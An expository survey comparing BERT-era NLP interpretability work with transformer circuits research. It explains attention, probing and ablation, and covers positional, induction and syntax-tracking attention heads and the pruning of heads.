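# Findings Reached Twice: BERT-Era Analysis and Transformer Circuits Research

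## The two research communities and the parts of a transformer

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text or fill a blank in it. Almost all language models are now transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer's developers choose its layout and training data, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers (the weights) that determine its output, and nobody records what any of them is for. Between about 2018 and 2023, two groups of researchers tried to find out by analyzing trained models. They worked largely separately and reported many of the same findings.

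The older group came out of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its members had been analysing linguistic structure in recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers, since about 2016, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of both communities. In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented the model that the field went on to study most. The first dedicated workshop met in Brussels a month later (*Proceedings of the 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP*, 2018). *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019), a report by the workshop's organisers, describes work that manipulated a model's input and work that tried to decode familiar kinds of knowledge from its intermediate vectors. In 2020, *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva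 and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed more than 150 studies of BERT alone. Researchers in this tradition, NLP analysis for short, mostly aimed to describe which linguistic properties BERT or a translation model represents, and in which layer or component.

Circuits research began with vision models. Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of articles on these models by OpenAI researchers, and some of the people involved then moved to Anthropic and turned to language. There Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared their task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They said their work differed from earlier studies of attention in its goal, which was an end-to-end account of the computation rather than a description of attention patterns. They started with toy transformers of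 at most two layers, while others in the same circle worked on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Many people joined this community because they feared catastrophe from advanced AI, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong, which many NLP researchers did not follow. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) says that both communities had AI safety as their goal, but the history it cites for this, by Saphra and Wiegreffe, associates that motive with the circuits community. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still associates the term "mechanistic interpretability" with Anthropic and AI safety circles, but notes that academic labs increasingly do the same work.

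### One token's way through the network

A model given the text "The keys to the cabinet" has to predict the next word. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list (BERT's has 30,000 entries). A good continuation is "are", which is plural because of "keys", three positions before "cabinet".

The model holds an embedding matrix, $W_E$, with one learned vector for each token on the list. Looking up "cabinet" yields a list of $d$ numbers, 512 in the original transformer and 768 in the smaller version of BERT. To register word order, the model adds a second vector that depends on the position. The sum starts off a running vector which this position keeps to the end. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, first through attention and then through a feed-forward layer (FFN):

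$$x'_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x)_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x'_i + \mathrm{FFN}(x'_i)$$

where $i$ is the position. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. NLP papers usually call it an embedding, a hidden state or a representation, and a newcomer can easily miss that the two literatures were measuring the same object. Elhage and colleagues avoided "embedding" partly because they believed that the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens.

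One complication is layer normalisation, a rescaling step that keeps training stable. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that early transformers apply it after each addition and modern ones before each block. BERT follows the early layout, so the rescaling acts on the running vector itself, and describing that vector as a plain sum is slightly less accurate for BERT than for GPT-2. For a fixed input, though, the step is close to linear, so analysts can fold most of it into the neighbouring weights.

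Attention is the only step at which information passes between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

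$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original design. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, long vectors would produce scores so large that the softmax would pass back almost no training signal. Suppose the scaled scores for the position of "cabinet" are 3 for "keys" and 0 for each of the other four tokens, including "cabinet" itself. Then "keys" receives about 83 per cent of the attention and each of the others about 4 per cent. The weights are always positive and add up to one, so a head must always attend to something.

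The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix, so that what it adds to the residual stream at position $i$ is

$$W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

If the value vector at "keys" encodes that the word is plural, that information has now reached the last position. In the formula, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head takes information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes and in what form it passes it on. Vaswani and colleagues had described a layer's heads as one stacked block multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is the same as running each head separately and adding the results, so it makes sense to discuss what a single head contributes. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all.

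Next comes the feed-forward layer, which treats each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

$W_1$ maps the vector onto a larger set of hidden units, four times $d$ in both BERT and the original transformer. $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinearity (in the original transformer, it replaces negative numbers with zero), and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants. Each hidden unit is called a neuron. Its input weights, a row of $W_1$, determine which vectors activate it. When active, it adds its output weights, a column of $W_2$, to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron is at least a reasonable thing to examine. The same does not hold for a single coordinate of the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that connects to it, without changing the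 output.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, so is the logit for "are", which Ferrando and colleagues write as one term for the original embedding, one for each attention head and one for each feed-forward layer.

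### Masked words and next words

The 2017 translation model had an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the source sentence, and every position in it can attend to every other. The decoder produces the translation one token at a time. A mask sets its attention scores for later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. BERT uses only the encoder, and GPT-2 uses only the decoder.

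A decoder learns to predict the next token at each position. An encoder could not learn from that task, because it can already see the next token. Devlin and colleagues therefore selected 15 per cent of the tokens at random and trained BERT to recover them from the words on both sides. They replaced only 80 per cent of the selected tokens with a special mask token, because that token never occurs in the texts on which people later use the model. They replaced another 10 per cent with random tokens and left the other 10 per cent unchanged.

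BERT was also trained to tell whether one passage had followed another in the source text. Its input format uses two special tokens, neither of which represents a word. [CLS] comes at the start of every input, and classifiers use its final vector. [SEP] separates the two passages and in practice also ends the input. Decoder models often have a start token before the text instead (with GPT-2, researchers commonly use its end-of-document marker). The causal mask lets the start token attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever text follows.

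These differences limit what one can compare. A head that attends to the following token can exist in BERT but not in GPT-2. GPT-2 uses the final vector at "cabinet" to predict "are", while BERT uses it, if for anything, to recover "cabinet" itself. Otherwise the two designs are very close. Devlin and colleagues deliberately gave the smaller BERT the same dimensions as OpenAI's first GPT, and called the two nearly identical apart from the attention mask. The smallest GPT-2 also has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

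### Inspection, probing and intervention

The easiest evidence to gather comes from inspection, which means recording attention weights or neuron activations on a set of sentences, or reading the model's weights directly. Recordings can show that a pattern exists, such as a head giving most of its attention to the previous token, and how common it is in those sentences, but not whether it matters for the output. An attention weight multiplies a value vector, so even a large weight has little effect if the vector is short. Rogers and colleagues describe a dispute, under way since 2019, over how far, if at all, attention weights explain predictions.

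One advantage of reading weights is that a product of weight matrices does not depend on which sentences a researcher chose. Elhage and colleagues used such products to tabulate, for one-layer models, which earlier tokens raise the probability of which next tokens. This was possible only because they left out the feed-forward layers, whose nonlinearity prevents the matrices on either side of it from being combined into a single product.

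Researchers use probing to find out what information a layer holds. They run text through a trained model, save the vectors from one layer and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from them, such as each word's part of speech (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from that layer. But high accuracy is hard to define, because probes extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, and a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed also training the probe on a control task, where words have random labels and only memorisation can help, and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. On part-of-speech tagging, this difference was larger for linear probes than for multi-layer probes with similar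 accuracy on the real task.

Even when a probe passes this check, the model may not use the information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the layer may hold the information in a form that the probe cannot detect.

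Researchers have to intervene in a model to learn what it uses. In an ablation, they overwrite the output of a head or neuron with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input (called activation patching), and measure how the model's predictions change. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a set of components necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is overwritten. They estimate that a typical published circuit, a connected set of components that together produce a behaviour, explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in that behaviour.

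Interventions can also aim at information instead of components. In amnesic probing, researchers train a linear probe, take the direction $w$ along which it separates the property, and delete that direction from every vector $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

They then train a new probe and repeat the process until a linear probe can find little more. The 2021 study that introduced the technique found that removing some easily decoded properties made little difference to word prediction. In a 2018 experiment, however, researchers used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's internal vectors, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. So probes sometimes find information the model uses, but a probe's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell when this has happened.

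A clear drop in performance after an ablation is the most direct evidence available that a component contributes, although the ablation may have damaged more than its target. The lack of a drop is much weaker evidence that the component does not contribute. Barez and colleagues warn that other parts of the network may hold the same information or provide another route to the same output.

NLP analysis used causal interventions as well as probing, so the two communities can't be neatly separated by whether they probed or intervened. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many early NLP studies of single neurons included causal tests. They also trace activation patching, which circuits researchers often credit to a 2022 paper, to two papers from 2020.

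### The paired findings and their dates

Most of the years below follow the citations in Saphra and Wiegreffe, Rogers and colleagues, and Ferrando and colleagues; some preprints came out a year earlier. A few entries do not fit neatly in their column. The 2023 work on tokens without content came from researchers who wanted to make text generation more efficient. Circuits researchers credit activation patching to the 2022 paper on feed-forward layers, but in a popular guide Neel Nanda, one of their leading figures, counted the technique, but not the paper, as mechanistic interpretability.

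| Finding | NLP analysis | Circuits research |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to a neighbouring token | 2018, translation encoders; 2019, BERT | 2021, two-layer attention-only models |
| Heads that follow grammar or reference | 2019, BERT and translation models | 2023, GPT-2 |
| Heavy attention to tokens without content | 2019, BERT | 2023, decoder models |
| Intermediate layers readable as vocabulary tokens | 2022, decoder models | 2020, GPT-2 |
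| Feed-forward layers as memories | 2021, a decoder model | 2022, GPT-style models |
| Single neurons with a recognisable role | 2017–2019, recurrent and translation models | 2020, vision models; 2023, GPT-2 |
| Neurons that respond to unrelated things | 2020; 2021, BERT | 2020, vision models |
| An order of processing across layers | 2019, BERT | 2022, decoder models |

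## Attention heads that look at neighbouring tokens

Some attention heads give most of their attention to the token just before or just after the current one, whatever the text is about. The pattern is easy to see in a plot of attention weights. Raganato and Tiedemann reported it for translation encoders in 2018, and over the next two years NLP researchers counted such heads and tested whether a translation model has to learn them. In 2021, circuits researchers found them again in much smaller models and worked out what one of them contributed to the heads in the next layer.

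### Positional heads in BERT and translation models

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran the smaller BERT on 1,000 random stretches of Wikipedia, each up to 128 tokens long, and recorded where its 144 heads attended. Most heads gave little attention to the current token. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave on average more than half of their attention to the previous token. Five others, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, gave on average more than half to the next token. So about 6 per cent of BERT's heads mainly attend to a neighbouring token, and most of these are in the lower half of the network.

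Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used a different criterion, calling an encoder head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90 per cent of the time. In their models, which translated English into Russian, German and French, that position was in practice always one token back or one token ahead. They also estimated how much each head contributed to the predicted word by dividing the word's score backwards through the network. The positional heads were largely the same ones that this method ranked highest.

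A head can meet one criterion and fail the other. A head that gives the previous token a weight of 0.95 for 60 per cent of tokens, and zero for the rest, averages 0.57, so it passes Clark and colleagues' test but fails the other. A head that always gives the previous token 0.3 and spreads the remaining weight thinly over many tokens fails Clark and colleagues' test but passes the other. The difference probably matters little here, because the largest weight averaged more than 0.8 in every positional head that Voita and colleagues found.

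A related kind of head joins up the pieces of a word. Tokenisers split rarer words into pieces, which a model must combine to treat them as one word. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, found such a head after replacing the softmax in attention with a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. How concentrated each head's attention should be was learned during training. In the first encoder layer of their English–German model, one head usually attended only to the current token. When that token was part of a split or hyphenated word, the head often spread its weight over the two or three neighbouring pieces. It kept 99 per cent of its weight inside the word.

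The altered formula may have helped to produce this head. Correia and colleagues scored how strongly one piece of a word attends to the others in each head. No head in their ordinary softmax model scored above 80 per cent, while two heads in the altered model scored 88.5 and 89.8 per cent. Previous-token heads did not depend on the altered formula. The softmax model had three, and the middle one gave the previous token 93.5 per cent of its attention.

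### Fixed patterns in place of learned ones

If a head always attends one token back, its two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, implement a rule that a programmer could write in one line. In 2020 two groups tried writing such rules by hand. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) removed the queries and keys from every self-attention head in both encoder and decoder. Each head instead used a fixed bell curve centred on the previous, current or next token, with weights of about 0.40 at the centre, 0.24 on each neighbour and 0.05 on each token two away. The value and output matrices were still learned. The table gives the results in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations.

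| Translation task | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | Cross-attention fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, small data set | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 |
| English–German, large data set | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| English–Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 |
| English–French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 |

Replacing learned self-attention with fixed patterns barely lowered translation scores, except perhaps in French. Doing the same to cross-attention, through which the decoder takes information from the source sentence, lowered them more, as one would expect when word order differs between languages. When You and colleagues deleted self-attention altogether from the Romanian model, its score fell from 33.0 to 27.0. Information from neighbouring tokens was therefore worth about six points to that model, and fixed patterns provided nearly all of that gain.

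*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) changed only the encoder, but tested the patterns one by one. Seven of the eight heads in each layer had fixed targets: the current, previous or next token, the wider context on either side, and the start or end of the sentence. The eighth head was learned as usual. This model scored 24.63 from English to German, against 25.02 for one with eight learned heads, but the difference was not significant. The fixed patterns improved scores when there was little training data, by up to three points from Vietnamese to English.

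They then switched off one head at a time, in all encoder layers at once. Without the previous-word head, translation scores between English and German fell by about 3 points, and by more than 5 in a version with a single decoder layer. Without the next-word head, they fell by 1.4 to 2.1 points. Switching off the current-word head changed almost nothing, presumably because the residual stream already carries the current word forward. The learned head helped the model choose between the senses of an ambiguous word. On one test of this, accuracy fell from 83.4 to 81.6 per cent without it.

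This is causal evidence that translation models can make heavy use of the previous word. However, Raganato and colleagues measured the loss in models whose designers had put a previous-word head in every encoder layer, so the size of the effect may differ in a model that learned its own. The experiments also don't show what later layers do with the information once it has moved one position along.

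### A previous-token head and an induction head

Elhage and colleagues, who said their work followed the lead of earlier papers on attention heads, found a few positional heads in their one-layer models too. They explained how a head can pick out a relative position at all, given that it only multiplies vectors. Suppose the model represents position $i$ by pairs of numbers $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$ at several frequencies $\omega$. Moving one position back then amounts to rotating each pair by a fixed angle. If the head's query and key matrices together perform that rotation, the positional part of the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is a sum of terms

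$$\cos\big(\omega\,(i-1-j)\big)$$

and every one of these terms is at its largest when $j = i-1$.

Elhage and colleagues' main result concerns a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. One head in the first layer attended mostly to the previous token, and a little to the current token and the one two back. Several heads in the second layer performed what the researchers named induction, which no one-layer model can do properly. If the text has contained A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

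Take a text that begins "Ada Quill met the mayor" and later reaches "Ada" again, and treat each word as one token. Few training texts will have contained "Ada Quill", so general statistics about English are no help with the next word. The two heads handle it in this order:

1. In the first layer, at the position of "Quill", the previous-token head attends to "Ada" and adds a transformed copy of Ada's vector to the residual stream there. The stream at "Quill" now encodes both "this is Quill" and "Ada came before me".
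2. In the second layer, at the second "Ada", the induction head computes a query from the current token. Its key matrix picks up the "came before me" part of each earlier position. The key at "Quill" matches the query, so the head attends to "Quill".
3. The head's value and output matrices transmit the other part, "this is Quill", and this raises the logit for "Quill" as the next token.

The algebra is short once one multiplies the matrices that always act together. Let $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ (where a head attends) and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ (what it adds), and write $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$. If the previous-token head puts all its weight one position back, and one ignores the other heads, the residual stream at position $j$ after the first layer is

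$$x_j = e_{t_j} + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{t_{j-1}}$$

The induction head's score between the current position $i$ and the earlier position $j$ then contains the term

$$e_{t_i}^\top\; W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\; e_{t_{j-1}}$$

This term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. If the product of the two matrices in the middle gives high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy. It then adds its attention weight times $W_U W_{OV}^{\text{ind}} e_{t_j}$ to the logits. If this matrix product raises each token's own score, the head copies the token it attends to.

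Elhage and colleagues call the first product K-composition, because one head's output goes into the keys of a later head. (If the output goes into the queries or values instead, it is Q-composition or V-composition.) Induction needs K-composition, which is why it takes two layers in a standard transformer. A single head computes its score from the vectors at two positions, and in the first layer the vector at "Quill" contains no information about "Ada".

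### How well the explanation holds up

Elhage and colleagues tested the behaviour on sequences of random tokens from the vocabulary, repeated three times. Training-data statistics can't help with such a sequence, yet the heads attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, as the explanation predicts. On ordinary text with no earlier copy, they mostly attend to the first token.

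A second test used the weights alone. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For a matrix from tokens to tokens, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score, which both matching and copying require. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both the matching product and the copying product were overwhelmingly positive. The researchers had first picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but they concluded that this did not make the test circular, since a product can be large without having positive eigenvalues. They conceded that positive eigenvalues are not proof of copying, because a matrix that has them can still lower some tokens' own scores.

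One figure in the paper was wrong because of a software bug. Elhage and colleagues measured which heads feed which by dividing the size of a product such as $W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ by the sizes of its two factors. The bug multiplied the component matrices in a different order, which doesn't affect eigenvalues but does affect this measure. The faulty version happened to respond strongly to induction and filter out most other composition, which made the model look simpler than it was. In the corrected figure, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

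Causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Elhage and colleagues mention in a 2023 update to their article, showed that the simple explanation leaves out still more. Researchers replace every signal that an explanation treats as irrelevant with the corresponding signal from an unrelated text, then measure how much of the model's performance survives. They tested the induction heads of another two-layer model on tokens where induction is especially useful. Scrubbing under the simple explanation, in which keys come from the previous-token head and queries and values come straight from the embeddings, preserved only 35 per cent of what those heads contributed.

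Scrubbing one input at a time showed that the simple explanation was weakest for the queries. It preserved 90 per cent when the test covered only the values, 79 per cent for the keys and 51 per cent for the queries. Some first-layer heads attend mainly to the current token and earlier copies of it, which changes its vector before the induction head reads it. A revised explanation that allowed for this, and for matching on the last three tokens, preserved 86 per cent. The previous-token head thus does roughly what Elhage and colleagues said it does, but the two-head circuit is a simplification even in a model this small.

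### The jump early in training

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on. They measured this ability by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, where loss is the penalty for giving low probability to the actual next token. Because the weights of large models are hard to analyse directly, they defined induction heads by behaviour instead. On repeated random tokens, a head had to attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and raise the logit of the token it attended to.

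"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 decoder models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at many points during training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The gap in loss between positions 50 and 500 grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the change produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads, and very little in-context learning.

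Things that happen together early in training need not cause one another, so the group also changed the architecture. In what they call a smeared-key model, each head $h$ can mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k^h_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k^h_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\, k^h_{j-1}$$

where $\alpha^h$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ here squashes it to between 0 and 1. This in effect builds the previous-token head into the model. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

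There is also direct evidence for small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They had no such ablations for their full-scale models, and rated the evidence there as medium and correlational. They also noted a plausible alternative explanation, which is that if all heads that depend on earlier heads form in the same window, other kinds could account for more of the improvement in large models than induction heads do. The paper shows that induction heads exist in large models and form when in-context learning improves, but the claim that they account for most of that learning is still an extrapolation from small models.

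By 2021 it was well known that some heads attend to the previous token, and NLP researchers had already tested how much such a head can matter in full translation models. The circuits work added an explanation of what happens to the information afterwards, identifying the component that uses it and describing the computation in terms of weights. It also made the testable prediction that one-layer models would be unable to perform this computation unless something else shifted the keys. Attention maps alone would not have revealed this, since a previous-token head looks the same whether or not a later head uses its output.

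But the account does not cover BERT's five next-token heads, which cannot exist in a decoder, or explain why translation suffers without a previous-word head in the encoder. Not every decoder needs a previous-token head for induction, either. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then rotates that position forward by one, using the same kind of rotation that lets a positional head find its neighbour. Their own models added positional information only to queries and keys, so a head had no position to retrieve. *Induction heads*, an illustrated guide to the mechanism, adds that such models may be able to reconstruct positions, but reports no known evidence that they use this for induction.

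### Matching by rhyme, and a head with three jobs

Olsson and colleagues also found induction heads in their largest model that matched text loosely. One attended to the right place in an English, French or German version of the same sentence. They could not work out the mechanism of these heads, but guessed that both the matching and the copying used more abstract properties than exact tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers were able to examine how some heads of this kind work. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for browsing what a head does across a large sample of text, which they applied to Claude Haiku 3.5.

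In one poem, a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". There is no earlier "gleam", so this cannot be ordinary induction. To see what the head was matching, the researchers split its attention score into contributions from features, which are directions in the model's vectors that a separately trained network had found. The query side carried a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key side carried one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break. In this example, half of the earlier guess was right, because the head matched abstractly but copied as literally as a head in a two-layer toy model. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match across languages, between antonyms, between kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and between the first items of two lists. These looser heads are mostly in the middle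 layers, while early induction heads tend to copy literally.

Anthropic researchers also found, apparently by accident, a head similar to the word-joining heads of 2019. They had previously studied this early-layer head in the same model because it helps to work out the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Across ordinary text, it also attends from "ability" to "interpret" when the tokeniser has split "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" when it has split "1776". It seems to have much the same function as Correia and colleagues' head, although that head could spread its attention in both directions within a word, while in a decoder the later piece has to attend back to the earlier one.

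Voita and colleagues had earlier found that when they removed most of the heads from a translation model, some of the remaining positional heads began to follow grammatical relations as well. In the Haiku head, the three behaviours form separate clusters in the query, key and output vectors, which is good evidence that they are distinct. A firmer test would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and together reproduce the original, but Luger and colleagues have not done this. The seemingly trivial behaviour with years has a cut-off that neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed. The tokeniser splits all the years from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

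## Attention heads that follow grammar and reference

Unlike positional heads, which attend at a fixed distance, some heads follow a grammatical relation across any distance, for example from a direct object back to its verb. NLP researchers reported such heads in BERT and in translation models in 2019, and in 2022 circuits researchers traced a group of heads in GPT-2 that predict which of two people a sentence will name next. There is good evidence that these heads exist, but it is less clear how much the models depend on them.

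### Scoring heads against a treebank

A treebank is a collection of sentences in which linguists have marked which word each word depends on. In "The committee rejected the second proposal", "proposal" depends on "rejected" as its direct object, and "second" depends on "proposal". Linguists call the word that another word depends on its head, but this section calls it the parent to avoid confusion with attention heads.

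Clark and colleagues ran BERT on Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank and treated each of its 144 heads as a classifier that needs no training. Where the tokeniser had split a word, they added up the attention its pieces received and averaged the attention they gave. The guess of head $h$ for the parent of word $i$ is then the other word that gets the most attention:

$$\hat{p}_h(i) = \arg\max_{j \neq i}\; a^{h}_{ij}$$

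The head's accuracy on a relation is how often this guess is right for words in that relation. Clark and colleagues also scored each head in the other direction, from parent to dependent. Because many relations usually hold over the same short distance, they compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at the best fixed offset, such as one to the right.

| Relation | Best head (%) | Fixed offset (%) |
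|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the", "proposal") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations, using one head | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The direct-object head is more than twice as accurate as the fixed rule. The subject head's gain is much smaller, and the 70.4 per cent for nouns that modify nouns is not evidence that the head follows grammar, since always picking the next word does as well. No single head is good at syntax as a whole.

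With 144 heads to choose from, some would score well on some relation by luck. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* by also scoring a copy of the network with random weights. They used the larger BERT, which has 384 heads, and a different treebank, and they ignored the direction of each relation. The best head for objects reached 86.4 per cent, against 40.5 for the best fixed position and only 12.9 for the best head in the random copy. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained for longer on more text, reached 69.3 per cent, so the specialisation is real but its strength varies between models.

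Htut and colleagues also looked for a head that parses whole sentences. For each head, they computed the tree that joins all the words with the greatest total attention, giving the algorithm the sentence's true root. Even with this help, the best trees were only slightly better than those from a rule that attaches every word to its neighbour. They concluded that some BERT heads track particular grammatical relations, but no single head parses whole sentences.

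No single attention head has to cover all of the grammar if specialized heads cover it together. Clark and colleagues trained a small parser whose only inputs are BERT's attention weights and a standard embedding of each word. It learns how much weight to give each head for each pair of words, so it can rely on the determiner head for "the" and a noun. The parser picked the right parent for a word 77 per cent of the time, substantially better than the same parser with attention from a mostly untrained BERT. Because the parser is a probe, this result does not show that BERT itself combines the heads in this way.

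One BERT head often links expressions that corefer, meaning that they stand for the same thing, as "the senator" and "she" might. Clark and colleagues measured how often the main word of a mention attended most to the main word of an earlier mention of the same thing. In the fourth head of layer 5, it did so 65 per cent of the time. Picking the nearest mention was right 27 per cent of the time, picking the nearest one with the same main word 52 per cent, and a system of hand-written rules that also checked number, gender and person 69 per cent. The head beat word matching by 18 points on mentions built around a common noun, perhaps because it can match synonyms. The texts were at most 128 tokens long, so the test did not cover more distant references.

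### Removing heads from trained models

In translation models, Voita and colleagues called an encoder head syntactic if its accuracy on a relation was at least 10 per cent above that of the best fixed position. They found several such heads for subjects and objects. In an English–Russian model trained on film subtitles, the best head attended from verb to subject 77 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the best fixed position. In a model trained on a standard benchmark, the figures were 45 and 35 per cent. Voita and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that translating the subtitles requires more attention to subjects because they mix "I", "you" and "she", whereas 91 per cent of subjects in the benchmark are third person. Each model also had a first-layer head that pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

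To find out which of these roles matter, they multiplied the output of each head by a gate $g_h$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates. Counting open gates directly gives a quantity that gradient descent cannot work with. So each gate was a random variable between 0 and 1 with some probability of being exactly 0, and the penalty was the expected number of gates that are not 0:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h} \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big)$$

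A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate was fully open or fully closed, so Voita and colleagues could delete the heads whose gates had closed. They froze the decoder during this process so that it could not take over the encoder's functions.

The encoder had 48 heads. On the benchmark data, removing 38 of them lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. On the subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. With 17 heads left, the encoder still had heads for every role that Voita and colleagues had identified: neighbouring words, each grammatical relation and rare words. Pruning had mostly removed the heads without a recognisable role first. When they pruned the whole model, the encoder lost its heads before most others, and the cross-attention heads were the hardest to remove.

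The roles that survived pruning are good evidence that attention to grammatical relations helps translation, but weaker evidence about particular heads, because the network kept training as heads were pruned and some roles moved to new heads. Voita and colleagues also trained networks from scratch with the pruned layout, and these scored up to half a BLEU point lower than the pruned networks.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from trained models without retraining them. Removing each of the 96 encoder heads in an English–French translation model, one at a time, changed the translation score significantly in only 8 cases, and in 4 of those the score went up. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they could reduce any one layer to its best single head without a significant loss in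 performance. But reducing the translation model's last cross-attention layer to one head lowered its score by 13.6 BLEU points.

To prune across layers, Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly the loss responds to a small change in a head's gate:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial g_h}\right|$$

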